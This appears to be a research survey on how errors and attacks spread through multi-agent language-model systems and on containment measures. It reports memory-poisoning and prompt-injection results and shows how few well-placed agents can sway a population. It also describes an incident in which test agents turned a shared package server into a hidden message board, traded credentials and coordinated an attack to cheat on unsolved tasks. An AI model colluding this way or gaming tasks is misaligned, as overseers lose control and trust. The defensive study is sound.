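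The choice of model made about as much difference as the attacker's position. With the same kind of attacker, averaged over the three positions, 9% of honest agents switched in teams running on GPT-OSS-120B and 49% in teams running on Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model tested.

The ranking of layouts can depend on the model. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) studied how teams handle harmful requests, a different problem from a single corrupted member. With Qwen3-VL, the star had the worst rate, at 37%, compared with 20% to 21% for a chain and a mesh. The mesh was worst with Llama 70B. No layout exceeded 3% with GPT-5.4.

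Adding honest agents helps less against a corrupted hub than against other attackers. If agents divide their attention equally, the influence of an outer agent, or of one member of a fully linked team, shrinks towards zero as the team grows. A hub's influence does not, because each outer agent still hears only the hub. In the experiments, growing the team from four to eight agents generally reduced the attacker's success but did not remove the hub's advantage. In Yu and colleagues' star network, accuracy on facts fell from 75% to 71% when the number of honest agents rose from seven to nine.

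All six agents in these discussions answered the same question before hearing from anyone else, so each had an opinion to defend. An orchestrator, unlike the hub here, hands out subtasks, and a worker that receives one usually has no earlier opinion about whether it is the right subtask. The 65% may therefore understate the danger of a corrupted orchestrator.

### Early and late errors in a chain

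Huang and colleagues found that the chain was the weakest layout, but Yu and colleagues found that it was the strongest on two of their three sets of questions. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the chain's strength depends on where in the chain the corrupted output appears.

Their teams had five agents, all running on the same small open model. The agents predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime or would return to hospital, with 1,000 cases for each task. The researchers replaced one agent's response with a decision based only on the person's sex, and compared later decisions with those in a run without the replacement. Any later responses from that agent were its own, so it was not permanently corrupted.

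In a chain, replacing an agent's response with a biased one generally changed a larger share of later decisions when the agent was closer to the end. With the model Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the share rose from 17% when the researchers replaced the first agent's response to 30% when they replaced the fourth's. Most of these changes went against the planted bias, so the percentages measure how easily a message disturbs later decisions, not how often agents adopt its bias. Qwen3-8B, however, tended to follow the bias.

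Suppose each agent in a chain of five repeats an error from the agent before it with probability p, where 0 < p < 1. An error from the agent in position m then reaches the final output with probability p^(5−m), so errors from later agents are more likely to reach it.

| Corrupted agent | Error in the final output, p = 1 | Error in the final output, p = 0.8 | Later agents misled on average, p = 0.8 |
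|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 41% | 2.4 |
| Second | 100% | 51% | 2.0 |
| Third | 100% | 64% | 1.4 |
| Fourth | 100% | 80% | 0.8 |

An early error misleads more agents, but a late one is more likely to reach the final output because fewer agents remain to correct it. If agents only relay what they receive (p = 1), an error harms the output equally at every position.

This helps explain the conflicting results. Huang and colleagues measured the final output, and their faulty coders passed their work directly to the agent that produced it. Yu and colleagues averaged the accuracy of all the honest agents in a two-way chain. With the attacker at one end, only one of the five honest agents received messages directly from it.

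The calculation assumes that later agents can correct every error equally well, which is not true if an early error changes the task. MetaGPT's product manager comes before the coder, but its faults did more harm than the coder's. A tester that checks the coder's program against a wrong specification will find nothing wrong. In the experiment by Chataigner and colleagues, by contrast, every agent saw the original case and could judge it afresh.

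The same experiment confirms that the central agent is important in a star network. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the central agent's first response changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the central agent's own final decisions. Replacing the responses of one, two or three outer agents changed almost none of the final decisions, while replacing all four changed about 13.5%.

### Corrupted workers and corrupted orchestrators

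A team can withstand a corrupted worker and still be vulnerable to a corrupted hub. The claim that hierarchies are resilient rests on experiments with a corrupted worker and a leader who could compare answers, while the evidence that hubs are fragile comes from experiments where the hub itself was corrupted.

Suppose that in the 25-agent hierarchy every agent follows instructions from above, while the orchestrator and the supervisors each catch 80% of the errors in the results they receive from below.

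| Corrupted member | Error in the final result, with checks | Error in the final result, no checks |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | 4% | 100% |
| A supervisor | 20% | 100% |
| The orchestrator | 100% | 100% |

A worker's output goes through two checks that each miss 20% of errors, so 4% of its errors get through. No agent is above the orchestrator to check its errors. If each of the 25 agents is equally likely to be the corrupted one, an error reaches the final result in about 10% of cases. The orchestrator accounts for 38% of that risk, although it is only 4% of the team. The hierarchy has no advantage without the checks.

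An agent can catch errors at this rate only if it has something to check against, such as a second answer or a test it can run. In the 25-agent team, a supervisor might have to give the same subtask to two workers, which doubles the work for that subtask. The supervisors and the orchestrator may also overlook the same errors if they run on the same model, and a worker's error could then get through in as many as 20% of cases instead of 4%. None of these experiments tested a team with three levels and a different subtask for every worker, so the 80% is only an illustration.

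A flat team gives no member so much authority, but it gives every member direct access to all the others. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, an attacker in a six-agent star succeeds 65% of the time as the hub and 24% of the time in any other position. An attacker placed at random would therefore succeed about 31% of the time, or (65% + 5 × 24%)/6, which is about the same as the 33% rate in a fully linked team. The star is much more dangerous only if the attacker can choose its position or if the hub is more likely than other members to become corrupted.

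## How few agents can overturn a large population

One attacker makes up a sixth of a team of six, but a single agent has little influence in a population of thousands. The important measure for a large population is therefore the share of agents an attacker needs to overturn it.

Researchers usually study this question with conventions, which are arbitrary patterns of behaviour that a group shares, such as driving on the left. A committed minority is a group of committed agents that all promote the same alternative. The critical fraction is the smallest share of the population that such a minority must make up to overturn the convention.

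### Two agents and their memories

Most of this research uses the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and score by choosing the same word. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) uses a version in which language models choose without seeing each other's word. Each agent gains 100 points for a match and loses 50 for a mismatch, then stores both words in its memory, which holds only its last few interactions. Agents are prompted to maximise their own points, with no mention of a wider population.

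Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, chooses between the letters Q and M. Suppose agent 1 starts with Q, agent 2 starts with M, and the two keep meeting.

| Meeting | Agent 1 remembers | Chance it picks M | Agent 2 remembers | Chance it picks M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 51% | Nothing | 51% |
| Second | Picked Q, saw M | 95% | Picked M, saw Q | 0.5% |
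| Third | The same, then picked M, saw Q | 55% | The same, then picked Q, saw M | 85% |

At the second meeting, each agent switches to the other's letter, so they almost always fail again. At the third, both pick M 47% of the time and both pick Q 7% of the time, even though the agents had no initial preference. Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one.

### Why there is no universal critical fraction

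In the classic naming game, agents have no such leanings. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied agents that know word A, word B or both. A speaker says one of its words. A listener that does not know the word adds it to its list, and if the listener does know it, both agents forget the other word. Everyone starts with B except a committed fraction p, which always says A. If n_A, n_B and n_AB are the fractions of ordinary agents that know only A, only B or both, then n_B changes at the rate

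dn_B/dt = n_AB·n_B + n_AB² − n_A·n_B − p·n_B.

The first two terms describe agents that knew both words and return to B. The last two describe agents that knew only B and hear A from ordinary or committed agents. When p is small, gains and losses balance and most agents keep B. No such balance exists when p is above about 9.8%. Just below this threshold, 65% of the population still knows only B, but B disappears once p passes it.

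The share of committed agents needed to overturn a large population depends on the rules the agents follow and on the network. It falls to about 7% if only the listener updates its list, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). Zhang, Lim and Szymanski calculated in *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (2013) that it falls to 5% on random networks with an average degree of 4.

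The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varies widely between language models. In populations of 24 or 48 live agents, Ashery and colleagues found that it ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. Strong conventions took a larger share to overturn than weak ones. With Llama 3.1, agents that had agreed on the weak letter as their convention switched to the strong one without any committed agents.

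Results from a few dozen agents may not hold for thousands. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced live models with stored policies to simulate larger populations. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word for each memory, and simulated agents chose words according to these probabilities. The results closely matched those of live models.

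In small populations, early luck can decide which word wins. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

### Committed agents on hubs

Passaro and colleagues placed these stored policies on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. The policies came from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, with eleven word pairs such as "she" and "he" or "young" and "old". They used four kinds of network: a well-mixed population, where any two agents can meet; a regular network, where every agent has four links; and two power-law networks, where every agent has at least four links. The power-law network with an exponent of 2.5 has large hubs, and the one with an exponent of 5 has much smaller ones.

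They measured critical fractions in populations of 10,000, testing each word of a pair as the established convention. On the power-law networks, the committed agents occupied the best-connected nodes, random nodes or the least-connected nodes. The median critical fractions were:

| Position of committed agents | Large hubs (exponent 2.5) | Small hubs (exponent 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected nodes | 2.6% | 6.4% |
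| Random nodes | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected nodes | 34.9% | 15.4% |

On the network with large hubs, 260 well-placed committed agents can therefore overturn the whole population's convention by repeating one word, while it would take 1,600 randomly chosen ones to do the same. But deleting those 260 agents would do little damage, because the others would keep about 84% of their links on average and nearly all of them would stay connected.

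Overturning the population takes the fewest agents when they occupy hubs, because hubs take part in more interactions. Each interaction in the simulation is between the two agents joined by a randomly chosen link. In a round with as many interactions as agents, an agent with k links takes part in 2k/⟨k⟩ interactions on average. On the network with large hubs, that is about 13 for an agent with 55 links and about one for an agent with four.

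The degree distributions suggest that the number of links each agent has explains nearly all of the difference in how many committed agents an attack needs. On the network with large hubs, the best-connected 2.6% of agents hold about 16% of all link ends, as do a random 16%, and the least-connected 34.9% hold about 17%. On the other power-law network, the share is about 13% for all three positions. Choosing hubs therefore greatly reduces the number of agents the typical attack needs, but hardly changes the share of the population's interactions those agents must take part in.

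Hubs would have a smaller advantage if each agent in turn chose a neighbour to talk to. An agent with 55 links would then take part in about seven interactions per round, and an agent with four links would take part in about 1.5.

Passaro and colleagues constantly reshuffled the links in their control, so agents had no lasting neighbours. They used it to study how a population first reaches agreement, not how a minority overturns it. With fixed links, agents with few links typically took about 1.5 times as many rounds as hubs to reach a given rate of successful interactions. Reshuffling barely changed this gap at an 80% success rate, so the hubs' lead at that stage came from their greater activity. Lasting neighbours mattered earlier, since without them agents with few links took 15% longer to reach a 60% success rate, while hubs took only 4% longer.

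### How well-mixed tests can mislead

Earlier experiments measured the critical fraction only in well-mixed populations of language-model agents. Passaro and colleagues compared these with networks, placing the committed agents at random:

| Model and established word | Regular network | Small hubs | Large hubs | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, strong | 12.2% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
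| GPT-4o, weak | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4, strong | 12.8% | 14.7% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4, weak | 10.2% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ, strong | 42.2% | 37.8% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ, weak | 7.0% | 8.3% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1, strong | 30.7% | 28.2% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1, weak | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The well-mixed population is the hardest to overturn in the first four rows and for weak words with QwQ. Testing QwQ on weak words in a well-mixed population would give a critical fraction of 23%, although 7% is enough on the regular network.

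This gap must come from repeated meetings with the same neighbours, because a regular network with constantly reshuffled links behaves like a well-mixed population. If 7% of a well-mixed population is committed, every agent meets a committed partner in about 7% of its interactions. On the regular network with fixed links, about a quarter of agents have at least one committed neighbour and meet committed partners in at least a quarter of their interactions. These agents may switch first and then help convert their other neighbours.

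The order reverses for Llama with strong words. Well-mixed populations are then the easiest to overturn, so a well-mixed test would understate the robustness of Llama populations on other networks. The networks show no consistent order for QwQ with strong words or Llama with weak words. A well-mixed test also cannot reveal the danger of committed hubs, because every agent in a well-mixed population has the same position.

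The choice of words can matter far more than the network in determining how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. On almost every network tested, Llama populations that start with "her" or "short" switch to "his" or "tall" even with no committed agents, so these conventions have no critical fraction to measure. In a well-mixed QwQ population, replacing one word of the pair "young" and "old" with the other requires 99% of agents to be committed to the new word, while the reverse change requires 0.3%.

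### Reaching a convention in two steps

A convention that resists direct attack may still fall to an indirect one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues measured the critical fraction for every pair among eight emotion words in large, well-mixed populations (*Indirect tipping*, 2026). With a DeepSeek model, a 3% minority could move the population from "sadness" to "joy", but the reverse change required more than 63%.

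These differences can make it worthwhile to move a population through an intermediate word. In the DeepSeek population, no committed group of any size could move agents directly from "anticipation" to "trust", but a group could do it by first establishing a third word. When a different group carries out each step, under 10% of routes through one intermediate word need fewer committed agents in total than the direct change.

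Attackers can also succeed with fewer agents by promoting one word and then switching to another before the population settles on the first. In a population running on a Qwen model, it normally took a 17% minority to move the population from "sadness" to "fear" when "surprise" was also available. A 14% minority succeeded by briefly promoting "surprise" and then switching to "fear". If the minority switched too late, the population settled on "surprise" instead.

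### Populations that never fully agree

All of these attacks start from complete agreement, which a real network may never reach. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game with 16 live Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each with three neighbours. By the end, neighbours chose the same letter in 85% to nearly 100% of interactions on average, but the group often still used several letters. More letters remained in use in networks with tight clusters, and agents that bridged clusters matched their partners less often.

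Larger networks can split in the same way. Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2010), in *The Naming Game in Social Networks*, simulated the classic game on a friendship network of 1,127 school students. Only 10% of runs ended with a single word, while 55% ended with three. An attacker might have to win over each community separately, and hubs in one community might have little influence in another.

### From word games to working agents

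The percentages are poor estimates for agents doing real work. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and models differ so much that newer ones need to be measured separately. The two words also earn the same points, so agents lose nothing by switching once others have switched. By contrast, an agent that can check a claim has a reason to resist a wrong one, however often it hears it.

The stored policies are also limited because they represent an agent that knows only its last five interactions and cannot tell its partners apart. A live agent with a longer record might notice that some partners always use the same word and start ignoring them. Hubs would probably keep their advantage with other agents that respond to repetition, since it comes mainly from how often hubs interact.

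The percentages also don't apply to small teams. In the 25-agent hierarchy, the five workers under a committed supervisor have no other neighbour, so they hear only the supervisor's word and will probably adopt it. One agent, or 4% of the team, can thus control six, including itself. Chance also matters more in a small team. Xie and colleagues showed that in any finite well-mixed population, even a committed minority below the threshold eventually wins, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of agents. The threshold is therefore an effective barrier for 10,000 agents but a much weaker one for 25.

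## Shared memory, document stores, tool servers and models as common points of failure

A committed agent wins over a population by repeating one word to every agent it meets. A false entry in a shared memory can have a similar effect, because every agent that looks it up gets the same wrong answer, even long after the agent that wrote it has stopped. Such a memory is a coupling layer, a shared resource through which one agent can affect others. Document collections and tool servers can also be coupling layers, and a diagram of which agents message each other doesn't show any of them.

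### Agents that never exchange a message

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested how strong these hidden links can be. In each group of four agents, they gave two agents half of a calculation each. In one run, the first agent could work out that the digits of its number added up to 34, and the second that its digits added up to 39. The answer was the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither agent had the other's number. The agents could not send messages and were not told that other agents existed. All four used the same notepad, which looked private to each of them.

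Both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs of the original experiment, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt it from a written protocol. When each agent actually had its own notepad, no run succeeded in either the original or the rebuilt experiment.

The strength of the link depended on the model. In the original version, agents running on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 read each other's entries in all 50 runs, and agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. Most of the difference came from whether a model wrote down its intermediate results, since agents that could see another agent's entry almost always read it. The link also depended on the prompt, which normally told GPT-6 Astra's agents to check the workspace again before submitting. Without that sentence, they read each other's entries in only one run out of 50. An operator could create or remove a link between agents by editing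 such a sentence, and the change would not appear on an organisation chart.

Even a public price list can connect agents. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with the same costs competed as sellers. They couldn't communicate directly, but they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

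### Adding the resource to the graph

An analyst can include these links by adding the resource as a node and drawing arrows in the direction information flows. Each agent that can write to the resource has an arrow to it, and each agent that can read from the resource has an arrow from it. Two agents are connected through the resource only if one writes what the other reads.

The arrows also help distinguish cascades from common-cause failures. A fault in a resource that agents only read is a common cause. If agents also write to the resource, one agent's mistake can lead another to make a mistake, which is a cascade.

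Suppose that all twenty workers in the 25-agent hierarchy read and write one memory. Let x, y, z and m be the entries in the leading eigenvector for the orchestrator, a supervisor, a worker and the memory. Then

λx = 4y, λy = x + 5z, λz = y + m and λm = 20z,

which reduce to λ⁴ − 29λ² + 80 = 0. The largest solution is 5.09, so the memory raises the spectral radius from 3 to 5.09. With β/δ = 0.25, the growth factor βλ/δ rises from 0.75 to 1.27, past the threshold of 1, so an error that used to die out now spreads.

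The increase depends on workers both reading and writing:

| Use of the memory | Spectral radius | Growth factor at β/δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3 | 0.75 |
| All workers only read | 3 | 0.75 |
| All workers only write | 3 | 0.75 |
| Workers in two branches write, workers in the other two read | 3.26 | 0.82 |
| All workers read and write | 5.09 | 1.27 |

A read-only memory leaves the radius at 3 because workers cannot pass errors to each other through it. A false entry that arrives from outside can still reach all twenty workers directly. A write-only log can collect workers' errors but cannot spread them, because workers do not read from it.

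The memory also replaces the orchestrator as the most dangerous place for a failure to start. A failure that starts there has 3.9 times as much effect on later growth as one that starts with a worker. The orchestrator had four times the effect of a worker before the team had a memory, and now has slightly less than a worker. The memory does help when agents stop working. If the orchestrator stops, the other 24 agents remain connected through the memory, which leaves 276 connected pairs instead of 60 without it, although nobody assigns their tasks.

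This calculation treats the memory as one more agent, with the same β on each link and the same δ. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that corrupt entries can spread faster than checks on individual agents can contain them, because each agent trusts the store. That would raise β, but an agent usually looks up only a few entries in a large memory, which would lower it.

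Persistence makes matters worse. An agent may start its next task with a clean slate, but a false entry stays until something removes it. Let b be β/δ for the agents and r the memory's recovery rate as a share of theirs. The threshold is then the smallest positive b that satisfies

(1 − 4b²)(1 − 20b²/r) = 5b².

If the memory recovers as fast as the agents, the threshold is 0.196. If it recovers a tenth as fast, the threshold drops to 0.070. If nothing ever removes a false entry, the threshold is zero, because the entry keeps misleading agents no matter how often they recover.

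Real teams can have several such layers at once. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) estimate how strongly each agent influences every other agent through messages, memory, tools and task execution, with a table for each channel. They combine the four tables into one and treat growth in its leading singular values, which are related to the spectral radius, as one sign that a cascade is starting. Their estimates depend on how well one agent's activity predicts another's, so a cause that affects both agents could look like influence between them.

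### Shared memory

A shared memory can cause errors even when no one attacks it. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve several users from one shared store. In their example, a user asks how many patients a hospital had last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition. When another user asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent silently gives the wrong number.

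Entries like this changed a later user's result in 57% to 71% of runs, on tasks the agent had otherwise completed correctly. The researchers chose conventions that were likely to mislead and paired them with related questions, so the figures measure how easily an entry carries over, not how often this happens in ordinary use. When a language model removed such conventions before storage, the rate fell from 57% to 6% for a shared chat history. On one hospital database, where the stored records included program code, it fell only from 71% to 33%.

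Wrong entries in an agent's memory can last a long time. *MemDoctor* (2026) describes an experiment that distorted some of these records and followed them through a dialogue. At the end, 80% of the distorted records remained, and 97% of the wrong answers cited them. Distortions raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer. A memory that keeps the original evidence as well as summaries should therefore be safer than one that keeps only summaries.

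*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a summary of a toxic conversation can pass a toxicity filter and still steer later agents towards toxic behaviour. Deleting a false entry from a shared store does not delete the conclusions that agents have already drawn from it and stored separately. Cleaning up is harder still if the store loses track of where its entries came from, one of the failures listed in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026).

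The design of a memory system affects how much damage malicious instructions do. Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted such instructions in 155 tasks that each ran over several sessions. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, but the effects on later behaviour varied substantially.

Not every error takes hold, however. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* found contamination in all 20 models it tested, at rates from 20% to 100%, but the models tended to correct false facts that contradicted their training. They did not tend to correct planted preferences. Newer models may also resist some biases. Liu (2026), in *Memory Contagion*, filled a memory with answers that a judge had picked partly for their length. An older DeepSeek model that read them began to write longer answers, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did not, nor did Claude Sonnet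 4.6 in a single exploratory run. A bias towards citing authorities did not carry over in any of 15 controlled runs. An operator therefore can't assume that β is the same for every kind of error, even with the same store and agents.

### Document collections

Many agents look up facts in a collection of documents, such as a company's policies. *SMSR* (2026) contrasts these curated collections with agent memories, which gain new entries in nearly every interaction. If agents can only read the collection, a wrong document is a common cause of failure. Every agent that retrieves it gets the same error until someone corrects the document, while agents that never retrieve it are unaffected.

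The error can persist after the correction if agents copy it into their own memories. *Hidden in Memory* studied documents and web pages designed to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts, and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. Once stored, a false memory led to the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. It could also remain inactive and then resurface in several later conversations. *PerMIT* (2026) points out that examining one exchange at a time is not enough to defend against attacks that take effect in a later session.

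Agents that read the same faulty document in a read-only collection can all pick up its error, which is a common-cause failure. If they write the error to a shared memory, it can then spread to other agents as a cascade. Correcting the document keeps more agents from picking up the error there, but it does not stop the cascade.

A collection that agents can add to, like the library through which fraudulent proofs spread, is effectively a shared memory. Attackers may not need direct access to such a memory. *SMSR* cites an earlier attack that planted its records in shared memories about 98% of the time with GPT-4 and Claude.

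### Tool servers

A tool server can stop working, return wrong results or describe its tools misleadingly. Misleading descriptions can do harm before an agent uses any tool. Jing, Hu and colleagues explain in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) that under the Model Context Protocol, an agent's model often reads the descriptions first, and that they can bias which tool it picks. A misleading description can affect every agent that connects to the server for as long as the server offers it.

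A server that stops can idle many agents at once. Suppose each worker in the 25-agent hierarchy needs a tool server that is down 1% of the time.

| Servers | At least one worker idle | All twenty workers idle |
|---|---|---|
| One for each worker, failing independently | 18% of the time | Practically never |
| One shared by all workers | 1% of the time | 1% of the time |

The average number of idle workers is 0.2 in both cases. Sharing makes interruptions rarer, but each one stops all work, for a total of about 88 hours a year. No agent fails during these hours, and a message diagram would still show all 300 pairs connected.

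The best-documented case of a tool server coupling agents together comes from the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI ran its test agents in isolated environments but let them install software from a shared package server called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note there on May 12 asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write to the server, so they did not have to break in to do this.

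On July 4, heavy use by the agents caused an outage. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, which erased the message board, but by July 8 agents had created another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that more than 50 agents had joined the new board within a few hours. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that eventually used it took part in the attack. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in.

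The incident combined a common cause with a cascade. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Being stuck on such a task gave many agents the same reason to look for a way to cheat, even without any contact between them. They then used the board to pass each other methods, credentials and goals. Erasing the board deleted these messages, but agents stuck on unsolved tasks still had a reason to look for a way to cheat.

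The arrows in this network have to show everything the agents' permissions allow, including actions nobody expects them to take. An analyst who relied on the server's purpose would have drawn the server as a resource that agents only read.

### One model behind many agents

Agents do not normally alter the model they run on, so a fault in the model is usually a common cause of their failures. The fault lasts until the developer fixes the model or the operator switches to another. Reid and colleagues therefore list "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share weaknesses, separately from failures that cascade between agents.

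Anthropic observed that agents running on the same model can make the same choices. When 30 such agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive, and over half chose one of the same two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

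The same tendency can exhaust a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, and they flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117. Many of the agents came up with the same plan at once, without needing to copy each other. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models, but still to be more alike than people.

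A shared environment can trigger the same weakness in many agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of a company's codebase or a popular website with a feature that makes agents misbehave when they read it. Those agents could all misbehave at about the same time, and a monitor running on the same model might too. The foundation therefore recommends that monitors run on a different model, ideally from another family.

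A failure can also spread from one agent to another through a model if a single call makes decisions for both. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested two simulated robots controlled this way. Hostile text in one robot's observations affected the other robot in all five runs of one test and in three of five runs of a later one. Giving each robot its own call to the model stopped the text from affecting the other robot, even though the two still shared a planner and a memory.

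### How far a mix of models helps

Using several models helps only as far as they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If c is the average correlation between two models' errors, k models are worth

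n = k / (1 + (k − 1)·c)

independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Difficult questions explained only a small part of the gap. On three other sets of questions, the panel performed only as well as 2.0 to 2.5 independent voters would have. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and people also disagreed about many of the pairs, so the correlation may be different for newer models or for work with clearer answers.

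When a supervisor and the orchestrator in the 25-agent hierarchy each miss 20% of a worker's errors, the share that gets past both is 4% if their misses are independent and 20% if they are identical. If the two ran on different models with the same correlation of 0.391, the share would be 0.2² + 0.391 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 10%. This is about half the share for identical checkers, but more than twice the share for independent ones.

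It also matters which agents run on which model. Suppose the orchestrator has a model of its own, and each of four other models runs one supervisor and five workers. A fault in one of those four makes six agents fail at once. If the failure then spreads by the threshold rule with φ = 0.25, the total depends on where the six are:

| Assignment of the four models | Total failed |
|---|---|
| One model for each branch | 7 |
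| One model for the workers in a branch, another for their supervisor | 13 |
| Every model has workers in every branch | 25 |

Spreading the models evenly is the worst choice here because a fault in one model leaves every supervisor with at least one failed worker. When the orchestrator also fails, every supervisor has at least two failed neighbours and fails too. Keeping each model in its own branch limits the damage most, but each supervisor then checks work from the same model it runs on and is more likely to miss that model's errors. The middle arrangement avoids this problem but leads to six more failures when a model is faulty.

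## Circuit breakers, bulkheads and firebreaks

Keeping each language model in its own branch limits how many agents a faulty model can bring down, but errors can still cross between branches through messages and shared memory. Engineers have three main ways to contain a failure once it starts. A circuit breaker stops traffic over a connection once failures pass a limit, and tests the connection before reopening it. A bulkhead keeps a shared resource divided into compartments, so that damage in one does not reach the others. A firebreak is a gap in the connections between agents that a spreading failure cannot cross.

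The names come from physical safeguards. An electrical circuit breaker cuts off a dangerously high current, a ship's bulkheads stop one leak from flooding the whole hull, and firebreaks are strips of land cleared to stop fires. Michael Nygard's 2007 book *Release It!* popularised circuit breakers and bulkheads among software engineers.

Some common safeguards fit these definitions only partly:

| Safeguard | Classification | Reason |
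|---|---|---|
| One rate limit for all agents | None of the three | It caps traffic whether or not calls fail, and one agent can use up the others' share |
| A separate rate limit for each agent | Bulkhead | It divides the capacity permanently |
| Quarantine of a suspect agent | Firebreak, if it also blocks shared memories and tools | An agent that can still write to a shared memory can still spread errors |
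| Quarantine that ends after an automatic test | Circuit breaker as well, if a count of failures triggers it | It cuts and restores the agent's connections |
| Human approval | None of the three | A false claim crosses whenever the reviewer approves it |

Human approval works as a filter whose strength depends on the reviewer's workload. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that agents can act faster than people can meaningfully review. A reviewer who approves everything to keep up provides no protection.

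### When a circuit breaker opens

A circuit breaker has three states. In electrical terms, a closed circuit carries current and an open one does not. These sample settings are for a breaker on a tool that all twenty workers in the 25-agent hierarchy use:

| State | Calls to the tool | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All go through | Open, once 10 of the last 20 calls have failed |
| Open | The breaker rejects all of them immediately | Half-open, after 60 seconds |
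| Half-open | One trial call goes through | Closed if it succeeds, open for another 60 seconds if it fails |

If the tool stops working after a long run of successful calls, the breaker opens after ten failures and then lets through about one call a minute. Without a breaker, retries by the workers, supervisors and orchestrator could result in 540 calls to the tool. A more cautious breaker would require several successful trial calls before closing, because a tool that can answer one call may still crash under full load.

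A circuit breaker's failure limit has to allow for ordinary errors. If a healthy tool fails on 10% of calls at random, the chance that at least 10 of 20 calls fail is about seven in a million. With a limit of four failures, the chance of reaching the limit is 13%, so the breaker would repeatedly cut off a working tool.

A circuit breaker can count the timeouts and error codes that an agent produces when it stops working. But it counts a confidently wrong agent's answers as successes, because they arrive on time and in the right format. The forecasting agent that misread 10,500 units as 105,000 would not have tripped an ordinary breaker, so an operator needs other signals to detect such errors.

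One option is to count failed checks. Reid and colleagues recommend checking each stage's output with fixed rules, such as a permitted range, or with a separate model. A rule against forecasts more than three times last month's figure would probably catch a forecast of 105,000, but it would miss a wrong forecast of 12,000.

Another method is to give two agents the same subtask and count how often they disagree. This misses errors that both agents make. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of over 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

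A breaker could also respond to the spread of a single claim, such as when ten agents repeat a figure that traces back to one message. But true claims spread too, so this signal is a better reason to check the claim than to cut a connection immediately.

The half-open test also has to change. The trial should be a question whose answer the operator already knows, because a misleading agent can reply without having recovered.

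### Dividing the shared memory

In the 25-agent hierarchy, one memory that all twenty workers read and write raises the spectral radius from 3 to 5.09. A bulkhead would give each supervisor's team of five workers its own store. With x, y, z and m as the entries for the orchestrator, a supervisor, a worker and a store, the equations become

λx = 4y, λy = x + 5z, λz = y + m and λm = 5z,

which reduce to λ⁴ − 14λ² + 20 = 0. The largest solution is 3.52.

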